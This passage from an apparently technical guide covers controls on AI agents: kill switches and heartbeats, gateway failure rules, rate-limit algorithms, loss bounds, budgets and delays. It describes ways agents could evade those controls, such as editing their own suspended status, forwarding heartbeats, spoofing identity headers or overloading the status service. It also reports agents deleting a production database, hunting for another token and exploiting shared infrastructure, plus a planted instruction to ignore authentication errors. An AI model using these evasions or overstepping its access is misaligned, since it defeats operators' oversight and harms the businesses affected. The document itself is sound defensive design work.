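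Heartbeats help most when the network fails. Without heartbeats, a gateway that can't reach its status service has to either refuse or admit every agent. Heartbeats let it still distinguish a sub-agent whose parent is running from one whose parent has stopped. For an operator with agents spread over unreliable networks, this may matter more than a shorter lag.

Deochake also tested the design with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After Deochake killed the parent, agents with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens still had most of the hour left. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent read a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, and the service refused all ten attempts.

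Stopping a single sub-agent is harder. In Deochake's method, the parent leaves that sub-agent out when it distributes heartbeats. But all of a parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, and the receiving service doesn't check which of them the parent sent it to. Another sub-agent could therefore pass on its copy and keep the excluded one working, and the design explicitly supports forwarding heartbeats between agents. The operator should also put the sub-agent's credential on a denylist.

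The design has other limits, most of which Deochake acknowledges. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats until someone tells every service to reject that key, which again requires a network. Storing the key in secure hardware makes theft harder, but it doesn't help if a hijacked parent can keep getting signatures from the hardware, so the operator needs a way to stop the signing from outside the agent.

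Lost heartbeats also stop legitimate work. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. But if delivery fails completely for 40 seconds, every sub-agent stops, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. The operator can add a grace period or send heartbeats in advance, but both lengthen the lag.

### When the status service is down

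A gateway that relies on lookups needs a rule for when it gets no answer. If it fails open and admits the calls, an outage disables the kill switch. An attacker could cause that outage deliberately, and so could a hijacked agent by overloading the status service with requests. If the gateway fails closed and refuses the calls, the same outage stops every agent, including those doing useful work.

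OpenAI chose to fail closed. If Control Room stops working, even through sabotage, the inference engines reject all requests until it returns, according to Diario TI. When OpenAI announced this rule, it covered research on the company's most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days. A research laboratory mostly loses time in an outage, but a hospital or a payment company might not be able to fail closed on every call.

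Such operators can set the rule tool by tool. During an outage the shop could refuse refunds and emails but still allow record lookups, which do little harm as long as the agent cannot pass the records on. Calls that move money, disclose data or delete anything should fail closed, because nobody can reliably undo them.

Another compromise is a short grace period, during which the gateway may reuse its last answer for an extra G seconds when the status service does not respond. A brief database restart then does not interrupt service. The worst-case lag during an outage rises to C + P + G, which the operator can calculate beforehand. The grace period should apply only to credentials whose last known status was "active". The gateway should keep its record of revoked credentials on disk, so that neither an outage nor a restart reactivates them.

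Partial outages can defeat a gateway that fails closed. Suppose the main database goes down while its replicas keep answering. The operator can't record the cut-off, but every gateway still receives the answer "active" and detects no fault. For the operator's side of a similar case, Lodderstedt and colleagues say that a program that requests a revocation and gets error 503 (service unavailable) must assume that the token still exists.

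The gateway also needs an age limit on the replicas' answers. Each replica can attach the time of its last contact with the main database, and the gateway can treat an answer older than the limit as no answer. Without this limit, P in the formulas is only the usual propagation delay, and the operator can't promise a maximum.

Failing closed also provides a crude backup. If the operator can't cut off one agent, they can cut off all of them by shutting down the status service.

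### Who may change the switch

The agent must not be able to change its own status, so it needs to be kept away from everything the check depends on, including the status database, the gateway's code and settings, the token issuer and the clock used to determine when tokens expire.

An agent could interfere with the switch without intending to escape. A coding agent might investigate why its calls are failing, see its credential marked "suspended" in a database it can edit, and change the entry as an ordinary repair. The PocketOS agent had also run into a credential problem when it searched for another token.

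More capable agents may also attack the surrounding systems. According to CIOL, the OpenAI agents behind the intrusion at Hugging Face in July exploited weaknesses in research infrastructure they shared with other work. They could have reached a switch on such infrastructure. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade a kill switch. Giving the status service a separate account, network and set of administrators at least adds barriers that such a system would have to break through.

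A switch inside the agent's own software offers less protection than one at a gateway. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for its agent toolkit, shows a function that shuts down an agent from inside the software that runs it. The caller supplies the agent's identity, the session and a reason from a fixed list. The function also rolls back the unfinished steps of multi-step jobs, which a credential check at a gateway can't do. But if the agent can run code in the same process, that code could alter the switch or erase its history. Operators can use both, but should rely on the gateway switch when they don't trust the agent.

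More people can have the power to stop an agent than to restart it. A shop might let any support staff member suspend an agent but require a senior engineer to lift the suspension. An automatic monitor can have permission to suspend agents but not to restore them. It also needs a cap on how many agents it can suspend without human approval, or an attacker who takes over the monitor could shut down the whole service.

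Someone with legitimate access can also bypass the switch by starting a gateway that lacks the check. OpenAI continuously searches for inference engines launched without Control Room or with the connection turned off, whether by accident or on purpose. An operator with several gateways needs a similar search, because one forgotten copy that still loads its keys at start-up would keep admitting a revoked agent.

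## Setting a limit on calls per minute

A gateway with a limit of 30 calls a minute may admit 30, 40 or 60 calls in a single minute, depending on how it counts. The four common counting methods all hold an agent to about 30 calls a minute in the long run, but they allow bursts of different sizes. Burst size matters because a faulty agent can finish a burst of refunds before anyone notices the first one.

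### Four counting methods

The simplest method is the **fixed window**. The gateway keeps one counter for each credential, adds one for each call, refuses calls once the counter reaches 30 and resets it to zero every minute. The shop's agent could make 30 calls at 12:00:59 and another 30 at 12:01:00, so the gateway would admit 60 calls in about a second. In some versions, such as the one *Rate Limiting Strategies* describes for the software library `limits`, the minute starts with the agent's first call. This barely helps, because an agent could make one call, wait 59 seconds, and then make the remaining 29 and the next minute's 30 in about a second.

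With a **sliding log**, the gateway stores the time of every call it admits. When a new call arrives, the gateway deletes times more than 60 seconds old and admits the call only if fewer than 30 remain. No 60-second period can then contain more than 30 admitted calls, wherever it starts. The agent can still make all 30 at once and then wait for the rest of the minute. The log should leave out refused calls, because otherwise an agent that reached the limit and retried every second would be refused indefinitely.

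The **sliding-window counter** approximates the log with two numbers, the calls made in the current minute (c) and in the previous one (p). At t seconds into the current minute, the gateway estimates the calls in the last 60 seconds as:

estimate = c + p × (60 − t) / 60

If the agent made 20 calls in the previous minute and 12 in the first 15 seconds of this one, the estimate is 12 + 20 × 0.75 = 27, and the gateway admits the next call.

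The formula treats the previous minute's calls as evenly spread. If the agent made 30 calls in the last second of that minute, the estimate falls by only half a call each second. The gateway then admits one call every two seconds, for a total of nearly 60 calls in 60 seconds. This is still better than a fixed window, because the second 30 calls arrive gradually.

The web infrastructure company Cloudflare chose this method because a full log needed too much memory and processing for its traffic. In Cloudflare's test on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly admitted or refused 0.003% of requests, according to Desgats in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. Those were requests to websites, and an agent that makes its calls in bursts could produce larger errors.

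A **token bucket** handles bursts separately from the steady rate. The shop's bucket holds up to 10 tokens and gains one every two seconds. Each call uses one token, and the gateway refuses calls when the bucket is empty. In any period of T minutes:

calls admitted ≤ 10 + 30 × T

With a burst of 10 calls and a refill rate of 30 a minute, the shop's limit allows up to 40 calls in a minute but only 10 at once. To guarantee no more than 30 in any minute with the same burst, the shop would have to lower the refill rate to 20 a minute.

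The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA) gives the same result while storing only one time per credential. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) describes how Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, adopted GCRA to replace a slower system. The gateway stores the time when the next call is due at the steady rate. With the shop's settings, each admitted call moves that time two seconds later, and the gateway refuses any call that arrives more than 18 seconds before it, so up to ten calls can arrive together. If the stored time has already passed, the gateway must add the two seconds to the present time instead. Otherwise an agent that had been idle for an hour could make about 1,800 calls at once.

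| Method | Stored for each credential | Most calls in one second | Most calls in any minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One counter | 60 | 60 |
| Sliding log | Up to 30 times | 30 | 30 |
| Sliding-window counter | Two counters | About 30 | Nearly 60 |
| Token bucket, burst of 10 | A token count and a time | 10 | 40 |
| GCRA with the same settings | One time | 10 | 40 |

For an agent that issues refunds, the token bucket is usually the best choice because it allows the smallest burst. An operator can also combine limits over different periods. For example, a developer at DomainTools, which sells data about internet domains, wanted to allow one call a second, 20 a minute, 200 an hour and 800 a day, so that a program could not use its daily allowance in the first minute.

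### What to count

The shop counts calls by credential, so its limit and its kill switch apply to the same agent. Counting by user would pool the calls of all the agents working for one person. *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (nate, 2026), a blog post from the gateway company Zuplo, cites a bug report about the server that Sentry, an error-monitoring company, provides for agents. The server allowed each user 60 requests a minute, and three or four automated jobs running in parallel used that up within seconds.

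Counting calls by tool lets the operator set a lower limit for refunds than for record lookups. But if each of the shop's three tools had its own limit of 30, the agent could make 90 calls a minute, so the credential still needs an overall limit.

A limit on the whole system protects the payment company and the customer database from all the agents together, but a few busy agents can use up everyone's allowance. Microsoft's agent toolkit includes a limiter that by default allows each agent 10 calls a second and the whole system 100, so ten agents at full speed would leave no calls for the others.

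The gateway should take the agent's identity from the token it has validated. Microsoft's example code reads it from a separate request header, so an agent that put a new name there would get a fresh bucket and only the system-wide limit would restrain it.

Counting calls by tool has become easier under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Since July 2026, the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) has required clients to copy the tool's name into an HTTP header. According to Körbächer's *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (2026), enforcing a rule such as "no more than 10 database queries per customer per minute" used to mean reading the body of every request, and many companies never wrote such rules.

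An agent could name a lookup in the header and a refund in the body. Servers on the new version of the protocol must reject such a mismatch, but older versions don't check for it, so the protocol advises gateways that rely on these headers to reject requests from older versions. If the shop's gateway checks which order a refund is for, it already has to read the body, so it can take the tool's name from there too.

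### Weights and simultaneous calls

A limiter can require more tokens for dangerous calls. Suppose the shop requires five tokens for a refund and one for a lookup. The bucket supplies at most 40 tokens in any minute, so the agent can make at most eight refunds instead of 40, and the most it can refund in a minute falls from $2,000 to $400. If a call requires more tokens than the bucket can hold, the gateway will never admit it.

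Some software uses a coarser division, with one limit for reads and another for writes. pkg.go.dev's *ratelimit* (2026), a package for a Model Context Protocol server, allows 120 reads a minute by default but only 30 writes. This would suit the shop poorly, because an agent that can email customer records to strangers may do more harm with lookups than with refunds. A single lookup might also return 1,000 records, so the operator should either count each record toward the limit or cap the number of records per call.

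A rate limit controls how many calls start each minute, but not how many run at the same time. If each refund took 40 seconds to process, an agent making 30 a minute would have 20 in progress at any moment. Sentry's API has a separate limit on simultaneous requests, according to Sentry's *Rate Limits*. With a limit of three, at most three of the shop's refunds could be unfinished when the operator cut the agent off.

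The gateway should free a place when the tool finishes its work, not when the agent disconnects. Under the Model Context Protocol, closing the connection cancels a call, but the server only has to try to stop the work as soon as practical. If disconnecting freed the place at once, an agent could start and abandon any number of calls.

### Choosing the number

The best guide to setting the limit is a record of the agent's normal work. Suppose the shop's agent makes three calls for each complaint, and the busiest minute in a month had eight complaints. The agent made 24 calls in that minute, so a limit of 30 leaves a margin of 25%. A limit based on the average could be too low, because an agent that averages six calls a minute may still need 24 in a busy one. If the agent never issued more than five refunds in a minute in that month, a separate limit of six or seven refunds a minute would rarely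 affect normal work.

The operator has to count the same things the limiter counts. Under the current Model Context Protocol, a call that needs a user's confirmation reaches the server twice, first without the answer and then with it. If the connection breaks, the client must send the call again as a new request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. Some servers count every message, including requests for the list of tools. Before enforcing a new limit, the operator can run it for a few weeks in a mode that only records which calls it would have refused.

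Limits designed for people are often too low for agents. GitHub allows 5,000 requests an hour through its main API, and nate reached that limit about two minutes into a single conversation in which an agent mostly read files and issues. Raising a limit to suit fast agents also lets a faulty one do more damage, which strengthens the case for separate limits on the most dangerous tools.

### How a gateway can exceed its limit

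If the shop runs four copies of its gateway and each keeps its own counter, an agent whose calls are spread evenly can make 30 calls a minute through each copy, or 120 in total. With fixed windows, it could make 240 calls within seconds. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol makes an even spread more likely. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the revision removed sessions and lets a load balancer send any request to any copy of a server.

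The usual fix is to keep the counts in one shared database. Alternatively, the load balancer can send all calls under one credential to the same copy of the gateway. The shop could also give each copy a limit of seven calls per minute, which keeps the total at 28, but the gateway would then refuse legitimate calls whenever one copy received more than its share.

A shared counter can still fail if the gateway reads and updates it in separate steps. Suppose the counter stands at 29 and ten calls arrive together. Each copy of the gateway reads 29 before any has added its call, so they admit all ten, and the agent has made 39 calls.

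To prevent this, the database should add one and return the new total in one indivisible step (an atomic operation). The gateway then admits the call only if the total is 30 or less. Redis, the database that Let's Encrypt chose for its limits, supports such operations. A token bucket or a sliding log needs several steps, so the database has to run them together as one script. A lock inside one copy of the gateway protects only the calls that pass through that copy.

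Some gateways, including Cloudflare, save time by updating their counts in the background, which lets callers briefly exceed the limit. This does little harm to most websites. An agent is riskier because it can make fifty calls in a second, before the gateway updates its count, so nate recommends strict counting for agents.

A restart clears counters held in memory, so an agent that could crash the gateway could repeatedly get a new allowance. Storing the counters in the shared database also prevents this. A gateway without a shared database can start each token bucket empty, which delays an honest agent's first call by only two seconds. Microsoft's toolkit has a related weakness. It gives an agent a new, full bucket when the agent's privilege level changes, so even an agent demoted for suspicious behaviour gets a fresh burst of calls.

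The shared database can also become unreachable. If the limiter fails open, the agent has no limit. Nexla's *Rate Limiting & Error Handling* describes a compromise in which each server counts in its own memory until Redis returns. For the shop, that would mean four separate counters and 120 calls a minute again. Setting the backup limit to seven calls per copy would keep the total to 28 a minute, apart from one extra allowance when the backup counters start from zero.

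### What happens after a refusal

Most web services refuse a call that exceeds the limit with HTTP error 429, "Too Many Requests". They may add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait, but this header is optional, according to http.dev's *429 Too Many Requests*. When the shop's bucket is empty, the wait is at most two seconds. Limits counted over long windows can cause much longer waits. Let's Encrypt used to count most requests by the week, and users who repeated a faulty request could use up their allowance in moments and be locked out for days.

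The Model Context Protocol doesn't define a standard way to refuse calls over the limit. One server returns error code −32603 with a Retry-After header, according to Pendium's *Rate Limiting*. Another returns code −32029 and gives the wait in milliseconds, according to Glama's *Rate-Limit Error Contract (v1)*. A program written to handle one server's refusals may not handle the other's.

The form of the refusal also affects whether it reaches the model. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its request, and says that they may also pass on protocol errors. A model that receives a rate limit error might wait, but it might also call another tool that achieves the same thing. It is safer for the agent program to wait and resend the call without involving the model. The program must treat error 401 differently, because waiting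 won't restore a revoked credential.

Some programs do not wait before retrying a refused call. In *Sanity MCP Server Error*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that Cursor sent many requests in parallel, ignored the waiting time given in the refusals and kept retrying. The server's tools then became unusable until the user restarted Cursor. Cometly's documentation, however, lists Cursor among the clients that slow down automatically after error 429.

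If ten parallel sub-agents share one allowance and are told to wait the same length of time, they all retry at once and most are refused again. Each should add a random delay to its wait and give up after a few attempts. Perk's server applies limits per user and tool. It slows calls that exceed a lower limit and rejects them only above a higher one. This spreads the calls out even if the client has no retry code, though the delayed calls keep connections open.

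Some clients retry requests that can never succeed. Let's Encrypt found that such clients made nearly half of all attempts to order certificates, and it began pausing them after repeated failures. For agents, nate offers a filter that refuses a call after ten identical ones within 30 seconds. It would stop an agent stuck repeating one call, but not one refunding a different order each time. The published code also reads and updates its count in separate steps, so parallel calls could exceed the limit.

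A limit that is too tight can block legitimate work entirely. Amazon's AWS Knowledge server once allowed about one request every 15 seconds from each network address. At the time, clients had to send an opening message and then request the list of tools. The server accepted the first request and refused the second, so clients treated it as broken. Amazon fixed this in April 2026, according to nate.

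A refusal in the middle of a job can also leave it half done. If the shop's agent issues a refund and then can't send the email, the customer may complain again and get a second refund. The refund tool should therefore reject a second refund for the same item, whatever the rate limit.

### How Microsoft's and Splunk's tools apply limits

The current Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to limit tool calls, but it doesn't prescribe a number, how to count calls, or whether to count them by agent or by tool, so products that follow it can behave very differently.

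Microsoft's gateway specification uses a sliding log with a default limit of 100 calls per agent in five minutes. This prevents an agent from making double the limit around the boundary between two fixed windows. The agent can still make all 100 calls in the first second, even though Microsoft says the log avoids sudden bursts and is therefore smoother than a token bucket. With the shop's $50 ceiling per refund, those 100 calls would allow $5,000 in refunds, compared with $500 from a full token bucket that holds ten tokens.

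Another problem is that the gateway in that specification requests human approval of sensitive calls before it applies the rate limit. A faulty agent could flood the approver with requests, and the gateway might then refuse a call that the approver had just accepted. An operator who builds such a gateway should also apply a limit before the approval step.

Microsoft's toolkit also offers token buckets whose limits depend on the agent's privilege level. Untrusted agents get five calls a second with a burst of 10, and standard agents get 20 a second with a burst of 40. A standard agent could make 1,240 calls in a minute, compared with 40 for the shop's agent. Limits this high may protect a server from overload, but they would do little to contain improper refunds.

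Splunk, which makes software for searching and analysing machine data, added rate limiting to its server for agents as a test feature. According to Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting*, administrators can set one limit for all tool calls and another for each tool. Both limits reset at the start of each clock minute. The documentation describes no separate limit for each agent, so one busy agent could use up the calls available to the others.

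Splunk sets no limits until an administrator chooses them. Each machine in a Splunk installation counts calls separately, so an overall limit of 30 calls a minute on four machines would allow up to 120 calls a minute, and up to 240 within seconds when the minute changes. An administrator who wants 30 in total would have to set the limit to seven on each machine, and even then 56 calls could get through around the change of minute.

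## How much harm a rate limit allows

A limit on calls per minute also limits harm, if the operator knows how long misuse can last and how much harm a single call can do. The shop's settings include all the numbers needed to calculate the worst case.

### Calculating the worst case

Suppose the agent starts issuing wrongful refunds at noon, as fast as its token bucket allows. The agent can't make more calls than the tokens in the bucket at noon plus those added before the gateway stops accepting its credential:

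calls admitted ≤ burst + rate × (detection time + revocation lag)

Detection takes 12 minutes, or 720 seconds, and the revocation lag adds up to 20 seconds. With a burst of 10 and a rate of 0.5 calls a second, the gateway admits at most 10 + 0.5 × 740 = 380 calls. To turn this into money, the operator multiplies by the most that one call can lose:

loss ≤ calls admitted × largest loss per call

At $50 a refund, the shop could lose $19,000. Network engineers apply the same bound to data traffic. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, plots a line that rises at the permitted rate and a parallel line that is higher by the size of the bucket. The total traffic from a sender that obeys the limit never crosses the upper line.

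The formula shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change to the shop's settings | Most refunds admitted | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | $19,000 |
| Cut-off takes effect instantly | 370 | $18,500 |
| Overall limit halved to 15 calls a minute | 195 | $9,750 |
| Detection in 2 minutes | 80 | $4,000 |
| Separate limit of 6 refunds a minute, with a burst of 6 | 80 | $4,000 |

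An instant switch saves $500, because the agent can make only ten calls during the 20-second lag. Detecting the problem in two minutes saves $15,000, and a separate limit on refunds saves the same amount. The shop can set the refund limit today without improving its detection. Normal work would rarely reach that limit, whereas halving the overall limit could slow the agent in busy periods.

The counting method matters little over an incident this long. In 740 seconds, a sliding log set to 30 calls a minute would admit at most 390 calls, and a fixed window with the same limit would admit at most 420.

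All these figures are maximums. An agent that also looks up records and handles some complaints correctly will issue fewer wrongful refunds than the formula allows. Before letting the agent run unattended, the shop can still compare the maximum with the loss it could bear.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation is valid only if every call passes through the rate limiter, the counter is correct, the maximum loss per call is known, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from each call. If any of these conditions fails, the real loss can be far larger than the calculated loss.

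The shop knows its maximum loss per refund because the gateway enforces a $50 ceiling. PocketOS, the rental-software company whose coding agent deleted its production database, had no such ceiling. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a 30-hour outage followed. A limit of one call a day would still have allowed the call that deleted the database. If an agent can use a tool this destructive, the operator has to remove the tool, require approval for it or make its effects reversible.

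Bulk reads cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop's lookup tool can also export the whole customer list. One call then takes 50,000 records and uses one token, the same as looking up a single customer. With a cap of 20 records per call, the 380 calls could expose at most 7,600 records.

The harm from several calls together may exceed the sum of the harm from each. An operator who assessed lookups and emails separately might put the loss from each near zero, but an agent that can do both can look up a customer's record and email it to a stranger. The operator has to estimate the loss from combinations of calls or block the dangerous combinations.

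Separate credentials can also multiply the loss. Suppose the shop's five agents each have their own key, and all five read the same product page, where an attacker has planted instructions. Each bucket correctly limits its own agent's calls, but together the five can make 1,900 calls and lose $95,000. The relevant count is the total across every credential that one fault or attacker can reach, and a shared limit on refunds would cap that total here.

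Finally, a single call can start a long job. Suppose the shop adds a tool that refunds a list of orders in the background. If the job issues one refund a second for three hours, it pays out up to $540,000. The gateway receives one call at noon, and the cut-off at 12:12 comes too late to refuse it. Mediation is incomplete because the individual refunds never pass through the gateway. The program that runs the job could check the agent's credential and spending before each refund, or the gateway could count each order on the list toward the limit instead of counting one call.

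### Misuse that stays under the limit

An agent can cause a large loss even when it acts slowly. Suppose a fault makes the shop's agent issue one wrongful refund an hour, and nobody notices for 60 days. The agent issues 1,440 refunds worth up to $72,000, nearly four times the worst case for the fast incident.

The rate limit allows about 1,800 calls an hour, so one wrongful refund an hour uses only a tiny part of it. The formula still holds over 60 days, but its ceiling of about 2.6 million calls and $130 million is not useful for planning. The shop can't solve the problem by lowering the limit either. The agent sometimes issues five legitimate refunds in a minute, so a limit low enough to stop one refund an hour would stop nearly all its work.

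Alarms based on speed also miss slow misuse, and with a badly chosen threshold they can miss fast misuse as well. Suppose the shop sets an alarm to fire when the gateway admits more than 50 calls in a minute. The token bucket never admits more than 40, so the alarm can never fire. An operator can cause this fault by accident by lowering the limit from 100 to 30 without changing the alarm, which then stops working with no error message.

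The alarm should count refused calls as well as admitted ones. An agent stuck in a loop might attempt 300 calls a minute, and its attempts would pass 50 after about ten seconds. If the alarm suspended the credential automatically, the gateway would admit about 25 calls during the ten seconds before the alarm and the 20 seconds of lag, for a loss of at most $1,250. An agent that stays just below the limit has no calls refused, so the operator also needs an alarm on admitted calls, with a threshold they can reach under the limit.

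### Budgets

A budget caps the total instead of the speed. Suppose the shop gives the agent's credential a refund budget of $2,000. The gateway subtracts each refund before it forwards the request, and refuses any refund larger than the remaining balance. Only a person can top up the budget. Until someone does:

loss ≤ the smaller of the remaining budget and (calls admitted × largest loss per call)

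If the agent goes wrong at noon with a full budget, it can issue 40 refunds of $50. Ten go through at once and the other 30 follow at two-second intervals, so the budget runs out at 12:01, eleven minutes before anyone notices. The worst case falls from $19,000 to $2,000 and no longer depends on how fast anyone reacts. Without a top-up, the slow fault also stops after 40 refunds, in less than two days instead of 60.

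The budget makes legitimate work harder. Suppose the agent normally issues $1,000 of valid refunds a day. A full $2,000 budget then lasts two days, so someone has to top it up about 180 times a year. If a faulty batch of lamps leads to $3,000 of valid claims in one day, customers with the last $1,000 of claims have to wait for a person. A budget of $10,000 would need topping up only every ten days, but would allow a loss five times as large.

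The protection also depends on what people do when the budget runs out. If a program restored it to $2,000 every midnight, it would become a rate limit with a long window. The slow fault costs up to $1,200 a day, and valid refunds add $1,000, so the daily cap would block only the last $200. If a person had to top up the budget instead, the fault would exhaust it in about 22 hours, rather than the two days that valid refunds alone would take. The early shortfall would give that person a reason to check the refunds, but this helps only if they check before approving more money.

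Budgets can limit things other than money. A budget of 500 records would block the export of 50,000. It would also stop an agent that copied the customer list one record at a time, long before it had copied the whole list.

A budget can also limit how many times an agent uses a credential. South prefers this to relying on expiry times alone, which works poorly for fast agents. The shop's agent needs three calls for a typical complaint, so a per-complaint credential could allow five, leaving two for retries. With that credential, the agent could refund at most $250, even if the revocation never reached the gateway.

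A use limit works only if all the services that accept the token share one count. If three services each checked the token offline and kept their own count, they could accept a five-use token 15 times between them. An agent that could freely request new tokens could also exceed the limit.

### Approvals and delays

Human approval can reduce the largest loss an agent can cause alone. If the shop required approval for refunds above $30, it could lose at most $11,400 without someone's consent in the worst case of 380 calls. Reviewing requests takes staff time, and approval helps less if staff stop reading them. South warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them by reflex. One person might have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day.

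South recommends that people set limits in advance on how much an agent can spend and how fast it can make calls, let software enforce those limits, and require human approval only for requests that look unusual or risky. Requiring approval for payments above a fixed amount, such as $30, keeps the number of approval requests manageable, but an agent can avoid the check by splitting a large payment into small ones.

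A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. Suppose the gateway holds every refund for an hour. If someone notices the problem at 12:12, the operator can cancel every refund since noon, because none has reached the payment company. The operator has to cancel the held refunds as well as revoke the credential, or they will start going out at one o'clock. Customers with valid claims wait an hour longer, which most would accept.

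The delay has to apply to every way of deleting data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours before the PocketOS incident. Its API carried them out immediately, and the agent used the API. The same call made the backups look unavailable to the customer, although Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. When Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API, it also applied the delay to backups. The agent's credential should not let it shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted items.

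An operator can hold an agent's outgoing email for an hour, but can't retrieve a customer record that the agent has already sent to a stranger. An hour's delay also wouldn't stop the slow fault, because nobody notices it within the hour. The budget remains the better protection against that fault.

### Budget overruns in practice

The best collection of budget failures covers the money agents spend on language models, not refunds or other harm to customers. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes 63 confirmed overruns that users of agent software reported between 2023 and 2026. In one of the worst, a user lost about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

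Khan started with agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars. A project qualified if it offered a setting for cost or token limits, or if someone had reported runaway spending in the title of an issue. Khan then searched the projects' issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The catalogue has 110 entries from 21 projects: the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

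The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects and reports partly for signs of overspending. It also doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble. It leaves out private incidents and closed products, and includes only English-language projects. Khan therefore claims that the problem recurs across independent projects, but doesn't estimate how common it is.

As a partial check, Khan examined 20 of the most-starred agent projects without filtering them for budget problems, and found relevant reports in 12. That makes it less likely that the search terms created the pattern. But one person classified those reports, many from only a title and a first comment, and the result doesn't measure the share of agents that overspend.

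A second person independently labelled the main catalogue. The two labellers agreed closely on whether an entry was a bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much less about causes (0.44). Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, but the exact number is not very reliable because of the weak agreement.

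Many of the bugs were fixed quickly, some on the day they were reported, but only after at least one user had paid for the overrun. Khan found no case in which the developers had caught one beforehand.

#### Limits that count the wrong thing or check too late

Khan also tested five existing ways of limiting an agent, using a retry loop like one in the catalogue. Under all five, spending exceeded a two-cent cap in every one of 30 runs. Three of them, in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limit the number of steps or turns rather than money, though some people use them as spending limits. In a related test with other models, spending under such limits reached as much as 1,395% of the cap.

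The other two did track money, but they checked it after each call had finished, so they allowed one call too many before refusing the next. That may be harmless when a call costs a fraction of a cent. But a refund gateway that worked this way would pay out one refund beyond its budget, and a tool that could move $100,000 at a time could overshoot by $100,000. To prevent this, the system has to check the budget before each action.

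#### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

Checking beforehand is not enough when several agents share a budget. In Khan's delegation test, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, where one unit is a thousandth of a cent. They made calls at the same time, and each call cost 23 units.

In the unguarded version, each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the units it used afterwards. In all 30 runs, all three sub-agents saw the full 60 units and went ahead, using 69 in total. The same fault lets several copies of a gateway read a counter of 29 and each admit another call.

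The locked version let only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Each had to reserve 31 units, a cautious estimate of the cost. After one reservation 29 units remained, too few for another, so the program admitted one call and refused the other two. The locked version never exceeded the budget in 30 runs. A locked version written in another programming language, Rust, gave the same result, although Khan ran it with a cheaper prompt.

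Dividing the budget equally among the three sub-agents beforehand also prevented overruns. With a budget of 60 units, each sub-agent received 20, which was less than the required reservation, so none could make a call. With 100 units, each received 33 and all three calls went ahead. Neither budget was exceeded in 30 runs.

The result of 30 overruns to none is weaker statistical evidence than it looks, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output every time, so the 30 runs resemble one run repeated. The unguarded version also fails only when the three calls together cost more than the budget. The test shows how the fault works but doesn't measure how often it occurs in real systems.

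Khan's own tool uses Rust's ownership rules to prevent the mistake. A program that lets two sub-agents hold the same budget won't compile, so the developer can't forget the lock. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python worked just as well. The tool also keeps the budget inside one running program, so a company running several copies of its gateway would still need a shared database to hold the balance.

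#### What careful reservations cost

The locked version refused more work than necessary. Two calls would have cost 46 units, within the budget of 60, but the cautious estimate left room for only one at a time. In a longer test, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of five cents. The program completed 22 tasks, spent about four cents and refused the other 18.

Nobody knows the exact price of a model call until the model has produced its output, so the program reserves money beforehand. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. The program returns the unused part after each call, but other calls can't use it in the meantime. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

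Some models also produce hidden reasoning that the provider charges for. Khan warns that the estimates don't reliably cover this, and recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning first. The shop's refund budget doesn't have these problems, because each request includes the refund amount and the gateway can reserve exactly that.

### Pricing each action before admitting it

Budgets for money and records offer no easy way to compare a refund with a deleted account or a promise made to a supplier. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a common measure borrowed from insurance. Each action has a reserve, a cautious estimate of the loss it could cause compared with a safer alternative. The agent can act only if the reserve fits within its remaining budget.

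The check has three stages:

1. **Quote.** The gateway classifies the requested action, identifies the safer alternative and calculates the reserve. Nothing happens outside the system yet.
2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits, the gateway subtracts it from the budget in one indivisible step and issues a permit for that exact action.
3. **Commit.** The program that carries out the action checks the permit. If the relevant data has changed since the quote, it refuses and the gateway has to calculate a new price.

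If the reserve for an action doesn't fit within the remaining limit, the agent falls back to a safer alternative. A large refund becomes a draft for a person to approve, and a deletion becomes a log entry listing what the agent would have deleted. The gateway records proposed changes to existing data without making them. An action that would bind an outside party goes to a person. The type of action determines the fallback, so the agent can't negotiate a more permissive one.

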